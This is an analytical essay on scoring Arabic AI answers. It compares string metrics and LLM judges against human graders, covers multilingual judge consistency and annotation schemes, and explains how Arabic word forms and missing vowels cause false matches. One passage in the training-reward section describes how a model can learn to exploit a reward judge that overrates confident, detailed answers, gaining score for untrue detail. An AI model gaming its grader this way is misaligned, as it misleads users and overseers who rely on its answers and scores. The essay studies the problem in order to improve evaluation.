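The averages that make the string metrics look nearly useless include tasks where a single reference text can't be expected to work. In creative writing, ROUGE has a correlation of −0.509. A good story can share almost no words with the reference story, so we can't infer much from this result about whether ROUGE can grade a factual answer such as the name of a city.

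Replacing ROUGE and BLEU with the judge changed the ranking a great deal. These are the positions of four of the 22 models:

| Model | ROUGE and BLEU | Human graders | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SILMA-9B | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

SILMA-9B topped the first leaderboard largely because it gave short answers, but people and the judge both put it in the lower third. This is the strongest evidence in *BALSAM* for using a judge, because a developer who trusted that leaderboard would have picked one of the weaker models.

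The judge, a newer Gemini model, ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash five positions higher than people did, so it may favour models from its own family. But it graded the whole test set of 13,121 examples while people graded only the sample, so the gap could also come from the different sets of questions.

### Verbosity or word forms?

*BALSAM* gives three reasons why string metrics failed: long answers score lower than short ones, BLEU often falls to 0 when the reference answer is short, and the same word can take different forms, so kitāb ("book") does not match al-kitāb ("the book"). Extraction shortens an answer without changing the form of its words, so the extraction results help separate the effect of answer length from that of word form.

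For question answering, extracting the answers raised ROUGE's correlation from 0.339 to 0.807 and BERTScore's from 0.408 to 0.852, so much of the metrics' failure on this task was due to verbosity rather than Arabic morphology. Since the judge also graded extracted answers, its correlation of 0.977 should be compared with 0.807 and 0.852. The gap is still considerable, and word forms, paraphrases and partly correct answers could each account for some of it. A normaliser that splits off clitics might have narrowed it, but the failure to match "book" with "the book" suggests that the team did not use one.

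There are two reasons not to generalise from this row. First, extraction lowered the correlation of all three metrics in reading comprehension, and *BALSAM* doesn't explain why. Second, the question-answering category includes items from ARCD, where the model is given a passage. A model that copies words from the passage will often use the same spelling and word forms as the reference answer. A chat model answering from memory has no passage to copy from, so word forms may matter more.

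Extracted ROUGE is best seen as a compromise in which a language model finds the answer and fixed rules compare it with the reference. Using a model for the first step reduces some of the repeatability that makes string matching attractive.

*CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of open questions about local knowledge, also counts against the claim that *only* a grader that understands meaning can score such answers. It isn't in Arabic, but it reports correlations above 0.85 between string metrics and human grades of correctness, which it attributes to the high proportion of names among the answers. The best language-model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, exceeded 0.95 in most conditions, and BERTScore did worse than simple word overlap. These are system-level correlations, so they show that string metrics can rank models well on such questions, but not that they grade each answer correctly.

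### Does the judge agree with people better than they agree with each other?

*BALSAM* reports an average correlation of 0.750 between pairs of human graders, and a correlation of 0.918 between the language model judge and the average of all three human graders.

This comparison favours the judge. An average of three graders contains less random error than one grader, so it is easier to agree with. Suppose that any two graders have a correlation of r and that their errors are independent. An additional human grader would then have this correlation with the average of the three:

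r√3 / √(1 + 2r)

With r = 0.75, the result is 0.82, which is the right figure to compare with the judge's 0.918. This reduces the judge's lead from 0.17 to 0.10. The judge would still be ahead if both correlations describe the same kind of data.

There is reason to doubt that they do. Even a perfect grader couldn't have a correlation of 1 with the human average, because the average still contains some error. Under the same assumptions, the highest possible correlation is:

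√(3r / (1 + 2r))

For r = 0.75 this limit is 0.95, but the judge exceeds the limit in three of the 13 categories:

| Category | Between human graders | Highest possible | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.837 | 0.969 | 0.977 |
| Fill in the blank | 0.691 | 0.933 | 0.944 |
| Logic | 0.598 | 0.904 | 0.945 |

The judge's first two leads over human agreement are small enough to be chance, but the third is harder to explain that way. A likely explanation is that the team compared the human graders on single answers and the judge on averages over many answers. Averaging partly cancels the errors on single answers, which raises the correlation. If the team did this, its claim that the judge beats human agreement is based on two different kinds of correlation.

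*BALSAM* does not state whether its correlations are over models, questions or single answers. The published averages for each model allow a partial check. For creative writing, average ROUGE and average human grade have a correlation of about +0.62 across the 21 models that completed the task, but *BALSAM* reports −0.509. For question answering, the correlation is about 0.5 across all 22 models and about 0.3 without AraGPT2, the weakest of them, and *BALSAM* reports 0.339. The creative writing figures are therefore inconsistent with correlations over models, while the question answering figures are consistent with them if AraGPT2 is left out. Neither result is decisive, because the ROUGE averages cover the whole test set and the human averages cover only the sample.

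The reported 0.918 is probably a correlation between averages of some kind, so it does not measure the judge's accuracy on single answers. If each average is for one of the 22 models, the correlations in the separate rows are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for ROUGE in question answering would run from −0.10 to 0.67 before extraction and from 0.58 to 0.92 after it. The judge's interval, 0.94 to 0.99, would still be above both.

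### A comparison on single answers

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, an English-language study, Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025) had eight models answer questions from four reading-comprehension datasets. Two of the researchers graded the answers to 200 questions as correct or incorrect. After they removed questions with a wrong reference answer, 161 questions and 1,288 answers remained. The judge model saw the question, the passage, the reference answer, the response and six graded examples.

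| Grader | Average correlation with people on single answers |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, counted as correct from 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

All three judges did better than the string metrics, so their advantage doesn't come only from averaging. The result depends heavily on which judge a developer picks. Exact match performed especially badly with Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers never matched the reference exactly. The model often added a unit or a percent sign, as in "93.5%" instead of "93.5".

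Ho and colleagues found no sign that a judge favoured its own answers, which makes the promotion of Gemini 2.0 Flash in *BALSAM* a little less suspicious. However, the researchers did the human grading themselves and graded each answer only once. The study shows that a judge can work well on single short answers in English, but it doesn't show how well the same judge would do in Arabic.

### When the score becomes a training reward

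Developers also use judges during training, where a grading error affects what the model learns. Bhatia and colleagues trained three models (ALLaM-7B, Fanar-1-9B and Qwen3-4B) on 5,000 Islamic questions in Arabic and English. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, rated their answers from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training method makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

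Suppose a model writes four answers to the question about Mahfouz's birthplace. The judge gives 9 to a fluent, detailed answer that wrongly names Giza, 7 to the single word القاهرة ("Cairo"), and 4 to each of two vague answers. Training then reinforces the wrong answer more than the right one, because the wrong answer is three points above the average of 6 and "Cairo" is only one point above. Random errors of this kind would partly cancel over thousands of questions, but if the judge regularly overrates detailed answers, the model learns to add detail whether or not it is true.

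A reference answer would help prevent this, but Bhatia and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the reward judge had one. The caption of their training example describes scoring against the reference answer, but the printed prompt contains only the question and the response. If they used the printed prompt, the judge had to supply the right answer itself.

This stage raised average benchmark accuracy over the two languages only slightly, by 1.25 percentage points for ALLaM-7B, 1.73 for Fanar-1-9B and 0.28 for Qwen3-4B. In Arabic alone, Fanar-1-9B and Qwen3-4B improved, but ALLaM-7B fell from 45.2% to 43.9%. That drop could be noise, and nothing links it to particular grading errors. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the benchmark, so the trained models could not gain simply by learning to exploit errors specific to the reward judge, though they could still gain from errors both judges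 make, such as scoring confident answers too highly.

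## The case for checking every judge against Arabic readers

A judge that grades English answers well may grade Arabic answers badly. It may misread a spelling or a dialect word, be less accurate about the people and places in the questions, or be more lenient with text it handles poorly. On this view, a judge's Arabic scores may well be accurate, but nobody can know until people who read Arabic have graded a sample of the same answers. String scorers need the same check, as the faulty article rule in the MLQA script showed.

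### How often researchers check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys how researchers use judges outside English. The survey team searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, as it stood in November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned language models and judging, 49 also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource" (having little training data). In 33 of those 49, a language model graded the output of another system or of people.

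| How the 33 papers checked their judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Against people or known correct labels, in at least one language | 23 |
| Only for consistency with itself | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 |

Ten of the 33 papers used OpenAI's GPT models as their only judges. The 23 papers that checked their judges include some that did so in only one of their languages. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The counts are also weak evidence about Arabic research as a whole, because a paper on Arabic alone could easily lack the words "multilingual" and "low-resource".

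The survey's Arabic example is a translation of MT-Bench, an English set of questions with follow-ups for testing chat models. The MT-Bench paper reported that GPT-4 matched human judgement more than 80% of the time. In 2023, Boughorbel and Hawasly translated the questions into Arabic and also used GPT-4 as the judge. According to the survey, they relied on the English result and did not retest the judge in Arabic.

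The 80% figure is for English answers to English questions. Translation changes the questions, the answers and models' mistakes, so the Arabic figure could be lower or higher. The survey cites evidence that judges overrate text from their own model, and if only a few models can handle a language, the judge is more likely to be the model that wrote the answer.

The survey also cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when people disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Arabic has a non-Latin script, but much of the survey's evidence of failure comes from languages such as Bengali and Odia, and models have far more text to learn from in Arabic than in Odia.

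### The same answer in several languages

A judge's verdict should depend on what an answer means, whatever language it is in. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested this with five judges and five sets of parallel texts, in which each item has the same content in every language. Together the sets cover 25 languages, though no single set includes them all. The judges graded only the datasets' own correct answers, so the right verdict was always "correct".

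Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater. Cohen's kappa compares only two raters, so they used Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number. If n languages grade an answer and n_c of them give it the label c, the share of language pairs that agree on that answer is:

P_i = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For example, if the judge accepts an answer in three languages and rejects it in a fourth, P_i is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. The observed agreement P is the average of P_i over all answers. Chance agreement P_e is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all verdicts. Fleiss' kappa corrects P for P_e as Cohen's kappa does.

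Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. A plain average over their five judges and five tasks is lower, about 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

These values are better than they seem. This table shows four of the correct-or-incorrect results, for XQuAD (questions about a passage) and WikiLingua (summaries). The last column follows from the other two and is not in the paper.

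| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Language pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, XQuAD | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, XQuAD | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, XQuAD | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, WikiLingua | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 accepted nearly every answer, so chance agreement was 95% and a few rejections lowered kappa to 0.14. GPT-4o had the study's highest kappa on WikiLingua, yet its verdicts there differed between languages far more often than GPT-3.5's. Llama 3.3 failed by both measures, and its verdicts on the same answer differed between two languages 31% of the time.

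Only one of the five datasets, WikiLingua, includes Arabic, and it covers summarization, so Fu and Liu did not test Arabic question answering. They compared the verdicts on Arabic and English summaries using Cohen's kappa, but they show the results only in a chart, without the values. They name Arabic and Telugu as languages where judges' verdicts agree poorly with their English ones, but their example, a kappa of 0.002, is for Telugu mathematics questions.

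Even a perfectly consistent judge can be inaccurate. If it wrongly rejected the same half of the answers in every language, its kappa would be 1 and its accuracy 50%. The test also can't detect false acceptances, because it contains no wrong answers. A judge that would accept any answer, even "Giza" as Mahfouz's birthplace, would score 100%.

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) used equal numbers of right and wrong answers and tried to use inconsistency between languages to improve the judge. The judge translates an item into several languages, grades each version separately and gives its reasons. If the verdicts differ, a program adds them and the reasons to the prompt, and the judge grades the item again, for up to three rounds. On Wino-X, a test of commonsense reasoning, this raised a small Qwen model's kappa from 0.22 to 0.39 and its accuracy from 67.0% to 72.9%. On Belebele,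 a reading test that is closer to factual question answering, accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.9%.

When Fu and Lu allowed more than three rounds, consistency kept rising but accuracy fell. A developer who tracked only the agreement between languages would have chosen a worse judge. A simple majority vote across languages also lowered accuracy on XCOPA, a test of causal reasoning, from 58.6% to 49.0%, about what guessing would achieve. Fu and Lu break down their XCOPA results by language, but Arabic isn't among the 11 languages in that test.

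### When judges agree with one another

Another way to check a judge without human graders is to compare it with other judges. Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues (2025) did this in Arabic in *Palm*, and also ran a human check. The *Palm* dataset has 17,411 instructions and responses about all 22 Arab countries, written by 44 native speakers in Modern Standard Arabic and ten dialects. GPT-4o, Command R+ and Qwen 2.5 72B were given the reference answers and graded models' answers for correctness from 1 to 10.

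The three judges had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.68. The ICC is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the graders. It is 1 if all graders give each answer the same score and the scores differ from answer to answer.

An ICC of 0.68 shows that the judges often scored answers similarly, but they could still have made the same errors. They had the same prompt and reference answers, and their training texts probably overlapped. If all three gave a 9 to a fluent answer that wrongly named Giza, they would agree perfectly on that answer, and the ICC would not reveal the error.

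Members of the *Palm* team graded answers from five models for the human check, with at least three people grading each answer. The sample had 92 items in Modern Standard Arabic and 20 in each of four dialects. The intraclass correlation (ICC) among the human graders was 0.67. The ICC between the human graders and the judges was 0.78, and the Pearson correlation was 0.76.

If 0.67 describes single graders, the formula from the discussion of *BALSAM* implies that one additional person would have a correlation of about 0.76 with the average of three people, the same as the three judges together. The judges were therefore about as useful as one more Arabic reader, which is a good result. Measuring only their agreement with one another could not have shown this.

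The judges matched human ratings less closely on dialect answers. People gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average of 4.15 for its answers in Egyptian dialect, almost the same as the 4.08 for Jais-13B, a much weaker model overall. The judges often gave the larger models, including Claude, more than 7 for dialect answers, and generally gave Jais-13B less than 4. The human sample had only 20 Egyptian items, and the judges graded a larger set, so this disagreement may be partly chance. Still, a strong overall correlation can hide poor grading in one dialect, so a developer who needs scores for Egyptian Arabic should check the judge on answers in that dialect.

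### What Arabic annotators record

A check is only as good as the human labels behind it. For *AraHalluEval*, Alansari and Luqman trained three native speakers with a background in language processing and linguistics. They wrote guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and revised them after a pilot. The annotators saw the reference answer beside each response and marked any of nine kinds of error:

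| Error | When it applies | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | Wrong person, place or organisation | Malian Bay is in southeast China |
| Value | Wrong date or number | Yahoo was founded on 8 April 1996 |
| Factual contradiction | The claim conflicts with known facts | Robert Peel was Britain's first prime minister |
| Source conflict | Sources disagree, so the annotator can't verify the answer | Syria's coastline is 183 km long |
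| Response conflict | The answer contradicts itself | A book about 48 "planets" has that title because astronomers knew of 42 |
| Generic | The answer is vague or imprecise | The Eurasian lion is "also known as the European or Indian lion" |
| Grammar | A language error obscures the meaning | A wrong verb in an answer about how a fetus is connected to the womb |
| Instruction | The model departs from the prompt | – |
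| Code-switching | Part of the answer is not in Arabic | "Maputo" in Latin letters |

These categories help a developer find what is wrong with a model, but they don't translate directly into correct and incorrect. Maputo is the capital of Mozambique, so the last example has the right fact and still counts as an error. One answer can also have several errors, so Gemma's average of 1.16 factual errors per answer can't be read as a share of wrong answers. To test a judge that returns "correct" or "incorrect", someone would first have to convert the nine labels into one verdict.

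Alansari and Luqman report no agreement statistic, so a reader can't tell whether the third annotator settled disputes over 2% of the answers or 30%. A smaller problem is that they say the annotators covered 5,600 outputs, but 12 models, each given 300 questions and 100 summaries, would produce 4,800.

*HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) used simpler labels that are closer to a factual grade. People labelled the answers of 17 models to 827 Arabic questions as hallucinated, not hallucinated, or partly hallucinated if the answer got the main question right but added invented facts. *BALSAM*'s extraction step would delete such additions before grading, so these labels could help show how many false claims it removes.

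The questions are deliberately difficult. Alansari and Luqman began with 1,500, removed 347 for problems such as ambiguity or conflicting sources, and tested the 17 models on the remaining 1,153. They kept only the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated, and wrote 500 new ones to target similar weaknesses. One question asks in which year the Saudi singer Mohammed Abdu performed with the Egyptian singer Umm Kulthum. They never performed together, so the reference answer is لا يوجد (lā yūjad, "there is none"), and an answer that names a year relies on a false premise.

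This selection makes *HalluScore* a poor guide to how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions. It is better suited to testing a judge, because it should provide many plausible wrong answers, which Fu and Liu's test lacked. However, Alansari and Luqman rewrote any dialect questions in Modern Standard Arabic, so a judge that does well on the set could still make mistakes on dialect.

### The cost of checking

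One objection is that human grading is too slow and expensive. The 17 models in *HalluScore* produced 14,059 answers to the 827 questions. At one minute per answer, one annotator would need about 234 hours to label them all, and getting a second opinion on each would double that. A developer who tests a new model every week can't repeat this work each time.

Human graders also disagree with each other. Those in *Palm* had an ICC of only 0.67, and Alansari and Luqman acknowledge that manual labels are subjective even with structured guidelines. The survey adds that a grader may not know the dialect of the text, and recommends recording graders' language skills and expertise. Native Arabic speakers differ in which dialects they know. Alwajih and colleagues had no team members from seven of the 22 countries, including Iraq and Libya, and relied on annotators from neighbouring countries.

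People can check a judge by grading only a sample of the answers. The survey recommends human evaluation of at least a small subset, with statistical confidence estimates. At a minute each, one person could grade 200 answers in under three and a half hours. If the judge agreed with that person on 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 85% to 93%. That is precise enough to identify a bad judge, but not to tell which of two good judges is better.

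A sample of 200 is less informative about false acceptances. Suppose the judge accepted 60 of the answers and the human grader found 6 of those wrong. The estimated error rate among accepted answers would be 10%, but the interval would run from about 5% to 20%. A developer who cares most about false acceptances should therefore have people grade extra answers that the judge accepted. Developers also have to repeat the check whenever the judge, the prompt or the kind of question changes.

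When people grade the same answer differently, their disagreement limits how closely a judge can be expected to match them. This is a reason to use at least two graders and to report how often they agree. The problem is probably smaller for short factual answers than for most generated text, since *BALSAM*'s human graders agreed more closely on question answering than on the average task.

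## Word forms and missing vowels

Arabic words change form with their role in the sentence, so a model can give the right answer in a form that doesn't match the reference answer. Many different words are also spelled the same when vowels are left out. A string scorer that accepts every form of the right answer will therefore also accept some wrong answers.

### Right answers in another form

In each of these invented pairs, either form could correctly answer a suitable question. The last three columns show whether each remedy makes the two forms match. The "Splitting" results assume that the scorer deletes clitics after splitting them off. Lemmatisation replaces each word with its dictionary form, or lemma, such as "go" for "went" in English.

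| Difference | Two forms | Transliteration and meaning | Removing marks and folding letters | Splitting clitics | Lemmatisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | ذهب / الذهب | dhahab / al-dhahab, "gold" | No | Depends on the splitter | Yes |
| Preposition | الصين / للصين | al-Ṣīn / li-l-Ṣīn, "China" / "to China" | No | Yes, if it restores the lost alef | Yes |
| Pronoun | سيارة / سيارته | sayyāra / sayyāratuhu, "car" / "his car" | No | Yes, if it restores the ta marbuta | Yes |
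| Broken plural | كلب / كلاب | kalb / kilāb, "dog" / "dogs" | No | No | Yes |
| Gender | فرنسي / فرنسية | faransī / faransiyya, "French" | No | No | Yes |
| Number | مصري / مصريون | miṣrī / miṣriyyūn, "Egyptian" / "Egyptians" | No | No | Yes |
| Case, shown by a mark | القاهرةُ / القاهرةِ | al-Qāhiratu / al-Qāhirati, "Cairo" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Case, shown by a letter | مهندس / مهندسًا | muhandis / muhandisan, "engineer" | No | No | Yes |

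A broken plural changes the inside of the word instead of adding an ending, like "mouse" and "mice" in English. An adjective's gender depends on the noun it describes. Edgar Degas was faransī because he was a man, but his nationality was faransiyya because the Arabic word for "nationality" is feminine. A model that answers "French nationality" therefore uses a different form of the adjective from one that answers "French".

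Case endings show a noun's role in the sentence. Most are short vowels, so removing diacritics removes them, but some add a letter. In Arabic, "He was an engineer" ends in مهندسًا, and removing the diacritic still leaves an alef that the reference answer مهندس doesn't have.

Folding letters repairs almost nothing in this table, because it was designed for spelling variants. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for translating English dialogue into Arabic dialects. Removing diacritics and folding letters in both the translations and the references raised its spBLEU, a form of BLEU that counts pieces of words, by 1.56 points from 20.80. The gain ranged from 0.64 points for Morocco to 2.68 for Saudi Arabia. Folding should be especially useful for dialects because they have no official spelling, yet most of the mismatch remained. Some of it will have come from wrong translations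 and paraphrases as well as from inflection.

Splitting clitics helps more, but correct answers can still fail to match. A simple rule that cuts the pronoun ـه ("his") off سيارته leaves سيارت, which matches neither سيارة nor the folded spelling سياره, because a ta marbuta becomes an ordinary ta before a pronoun. *Automatic Error Type Annotation for Arabic* (Belkebir and Habash, 2021) follows the Arabic Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text, in splitting off every clitic except the article. A scorer that did the same would still reject الذهب where the reference answer is ذهب.

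### Different words that look the same

The opposite error occurs when two different words become identical. These are worked examples, not errors that anyone has counted in a benchmark:

| Cause | Two words | What the scorer compares | Meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing vowels | عَمَّان / عُمَان | عمان | ʿAmmān, "Amman" / ʿUmān, "Oman" |
| Missing vowels | جِدَّة / جَدَّة | جدة | Jidda, "Jeddah" / jadda, "grandmother" |
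| Missing vowels | مَدْرَسَة / مُدَرِّسَة | مدرسة | madrasa, "school" / mudarrisa, "female teacher" |
| Alef maqsura folded to ya | على / علي | علي | ʿalā, "on" / ʿAlī, "Ali" |
| Ta marbuta folded to ha | كرة / كره | كره | kura, "ball" / kurh, "hatred" |
| Alef madda folded to alef | قرآن / قران | قران | qurʾān, "Quran" / qirān, "marriage" |
| Hamza removed from waw | رؤية / روية | روية | ruʾya, "vision" / rawiyya, "deliberation" |

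Alef madda, an alef with a wavy line on top, stands for a glottal stop followed by a long "a". Waw is the letter for "w" and long "u", and it can carry a hamza.

The first three collisions already occur in ordinary Arabic writing, so exact match would usually make them even without normalisation. Folding creates the other four, and a developer can choose how much to fold. *alkhder at AlexandriaX-2026* removes the hamza from waw and ya, but Sapirstein and colleagues do not, so their rules would keep "vision" and "deliberation" distinct. They describe their letter folding as the default in most Arabic language processing.

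A collision causes a false acceptance only if a model gives the wrong word of the pair. A model is unlikely to answer "hatred" when the correct answer is "ball". Amman and Oman are a more realistic risk, since both are places in the Arab world and a model could easily confuse them.

The question often settles which one a response means. عمان can only mean Amman if the question asks for the capital of Jordan, and Oman if it asks which country has Muscat as its capital. But if the question asks where a conference took place, عمان could mean either. Wei and colleagues' rule that question writers should ask "which city" instead of "where" also prevents this ambiguity in Arabic. It helps even with words that are ambiguous when all their vowels are written, such as تونس (Tūnis), which means both Tunis and Tunisia.

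Even an unlikely collision can cause a scoring error if the scorer searches for the reference answer inside a longer response. Suppose the question is who won a prize, and the reference answer is علي ("Ali"). A model answers لم يحصل على الجائزة أحد (lam yaḥṣul ʿalā l-jāʾiza aḥad, "nobody won the prize"). The verb takes the preposition على, which folding turns into علي, so the scorer finds "Ali" and marks the response correct. Token F1 gives the response 0.33, because one of its five words matches. This preposition is very common, so any reference answer containing the name Ali is at risk.

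A scorer can use vowel marks without requiring them. It first compares the letters, then rejects a match only if both strings put different vowels on the same letter. Unmarked عمان would match both عُمان and عَمّان, but those two wouldn't match each other. Inoue and colleagues distinguish between marks that identify a word, as in kātib ("writer") and kātab ("he corresponded"), and marks that show its grammatical form, as in kātibu and kātibin. The scorer would need to ignore the grammatical marks, or two case forms of "Cairo" would conflict. These marks are usually on the last letter of a word, but not if a pronoun is attached.

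Such a rule would rarely apply, since chat models seldom write vowel marks. It would be most useful for words like عُمان, where a writer adds the mark to prevent a misreading.

Some evidence from search suggests that removing marks matters more than folding letters. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) tested three models that convert text into lists of numbers and use them to find verses of classical poetry. The score is the share of queries for which the right verse was among the first five results:

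| Model | Original text | Marks and tatweel removed | Letters also folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| jina-v3 | 17.8% | 52.3% | 43.4% |
| gte | 2.3% | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| LaBSE | 9.3% | 36.8% | 33.3% |

Folding lowered all three scores, although it raised the share of queries for which gte ranked the right verse first. The last setting also removed non-Arabic characters, so folding may not explain the entire drop. These models learned from ordinary spelling, so folded text may be unfamiliar to them. That is a concern for metrics such as BERTScore and for LLM judges, which also process text with a model, but not for exact match.

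### What a morphological analyser returns

Lemmatisation is the only remedy that covers the whole first table, but to find a lemma, a program must first work out which word the letters represent. A morphological analyser lists every combination of vowels, meaning and grammar that the letters allow. The one that Belkebir and Habash use returns 16 analyses for أحمر. Nine are the adjective aḥmar ("red") in different grammatical forms, and the other seven are forms of verbs such as "redden" and "blush".

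It returns 12 for الحمراء (al-ḥamrāʾ), half for the feminine adjective "the red" and half for the Alhambra, the palace in Granada. It assigns both the lemma aḥmar, so a scorer that compared only lemmas would accept "red" as the name of the palace.

Saeed and Habash (2025), in *Lemmatization as a Classification Task*, found that words in a set of news articles had an average of 15.5 analyses and 2.0 possible lemmas. Much of the first number consists of grammatical detail that a grader can ignore. Their example عقد has eight readings:

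| Vowels | Transliteration | Readings | Lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| عَقَد | ʿaqad | hold, conclude | ʿaqad |
| عُقِد | ʿuqid | be held, be concluded | ʿaqad |
| عَقَّد | ʿaqqad | complicate | ʿaqqad |
| عَقْد | ʿaqd | holding; contract; decade | ʿaqd |
| عِقْد | ʿiqd | necklace | ʿiqd |
| عُقَد | ʿuqad | complexes | ʿuqda |

The word عقد means "contract" as an answer to "What did the two companies sign?" and "decade" as an answer to "How long did the war last?" As an answer to "What did investigators find in the safe?", it could mean "contract" or "necklace", and an Arabic reader would need more information too. Lemmas don't fully resolve the ambiguity either, because "contract" and "decade" share one.

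A tagger is a program that uses the surrounding words to choose among the analyses. In Saeed and Habash's news text, a tagger reduced the averages to 1.3 analyses and 1.2 lemmas. It works less well on meanings than on grammar. For بعقدها, it correctly ruled out a verb but left "in her contract", "in her necklace" and "in her complexes" as possibilities.

Short answers are harder to tag correctly because they provide little context. Suppose the reference answer is the single word عقد and the response is a sentence about a pearl necklace. The tagger might label عقد as "contract" in the reference and "necklace" in the response, which would cause a false rejection where plain string comparison would have found a match. Adding the question to both texts before tagging would give the tagger some context.

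Alternatively, the scorer can accept two words as a match if any of their possible lemmas agree. Belkebir and Habash do something similar in their program for classifying Arabic learners' errors. It compares all the analyses of the learner's word with those of the corrected word and, among pairs with the same lemma and word class, picks the one with the fewest differences. This suits error correction, because the two words are supposed to be forms of the same word, but it would be too generous for grading. The reference answer عقدة (ʿuqda, "complex") would match عقد even if عقد meant "contract" in the response, because عقد can also be the plural of ʿuqda.

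### Is matching on lemmas better?

Lemmas are a compromise between two simpler units, roots and stems. *A Lemma Based Evaluator for Semitic Language Text Summarization Systems* (El-Shishtawy and El-Ghannam, 2014) explains that roots group together too many words with different meanings, while stems separate words that belong together. Comparing roots would match kātib ("writer") with kitāb ("book"), because both have the root k-t-b. A stem is what remains after removing prefixes and suffixes, so comparing stems wouldn't match kalb ("dog") with its broken plural, kilāb.

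They added an Arabic lemmatiser to ROUGE and rescored summaries from an international competition held in 2011. The version of ROUGE shown here counts pairs of neighbouring words:

| System | Original words | Lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| CLASSY1 | 0.144 | 0.153 |
| UoEssex1 | 0.113 | 0.117 |
| TALN_UPF1 | 0.110 | 0.133 |
| CIST1 | 0.087 | 0.128 |
| UBSummarizer1 | 0.071 | 0.092 |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts, and UoEssex1 fell from second to fourth place. A metric that accepts more matches will produce higher scores whether or not the extra matches are right, so the higher scores don't establish the improvement that El-Shishtawy and El-Ghannam infer from them. They didn't compare either ranking with human judgement, so the new order could be better or worse than the old one.

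Lemmatisation also discards differences that can decide whether an answer is true. Mars has two moons, and Arabic can express "two moons" in one word, قمران (qamarān). Its lemma is qamar ("moon"), so a model that answered قمر ("a moon") would match the reference answer. The country name الجزائر (al-Jazāʾir, "Algeria") is also the plural "the islands", and a lemmatiser that treated it as the plural would reduce it to جزيرة (jazīra, "island").

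Anyone who still wants to use lemmas should run the same lemmatiser on both texts. Saeed and Habash found that datasets write the same lemma with different vowel marks, so two tools may give different outputs for the same lemma. They also warn that models that generate lemmas letter by letter sometimes invent implausible words. A cautious scorer could accept exact matches and send answers that match only after lemmatisation to a judge or an Arabic reader.

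### How language models handle vowel marks

An LLM judge has the question in its prompt, so it should be able to recognise that عمان means Amman when the question is about Jordan. It should also recognise that faransī and faransiyya both mean "French". It is much less clear whether it does so reliably, because the available studies test how models answer questions rather than how they grade answers.

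Inoue and colleagues gave nine models three sets of multiple-choice questions with no marks, with the marks already in the text, and with marks on nearly every word. These are average accuracies over the three sets:

| Model | No marks | Original marks | Nearly full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| Fanar-9B | 65.1% | 65.2% | 58.6% |
| Jais-13B | 59.8% | 60.1% | 47.6% |
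| Average of nine models | 62.7% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Occasional marks made almost no difference, which is reassuring for judges that read ordinary chat answers. Full marking hurt most models considerably, but GPT-4o very little. This may be partly because models read text in pieces, and marks split words into more pieces. On a separate collection of text, GPT-4o needed an average of 2.4 pieces for an unmarked word and 6.3 for a fully marked one, while Jais 2 needed 1.9 and 10.1.

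The drop may be somewhat exaggerated. The program that added the full vowel marks gets about one word in nine wrong, so the models sometimes saw incorrect vowels. Still, a small open model would be a risky judge for questions about the Quran, poetry or children's books, where full marking is common.

*When Similar Means Different* (2026) points to a greater weakness. It tests models on Arabic and Hebrew cognates, words with a common origin, some of which now have different meanings. Diacritics barely changed accuracy at identifying cognates (−1.8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and +1.7 for GPT-4o), but they reduced accuracy at distinguishing meanings by 45.9 points for GPT-5.4, 29.9 for GPT-4o and 9.4 for DeepSeek-v4-pro.

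GPT-4o was therefore almost unaffected by full marking in one study and badly affected in the other. The tasks may explain the difference, since an exam question gives plenty of context, while comparing cognates depends on the meanings of particular words. Grading a one-word answer is partly like both, because the judge has a question for context but also has to compare two words. These results are a reason to test a judge on marked answers, but they are too indirect to predict how well it will do.

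*Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (Eltanbouly and Rashwani, 2026) gives the clearest examples of confusion over vowels in Arabic question answering. The dictionary records how the meanings of Arabic words have changed over more than ten centuries. Eltanbouly and Rashwani's system searches 198,346 entries and passes the relevant ones to a language model, which answers questions about words in the Quran and Hadith (the reported sayings and actions of the Prophet Muhammad). They removed the vowel marks from the copy used for searching, because users often type without them, but gave the model the original, marked text.

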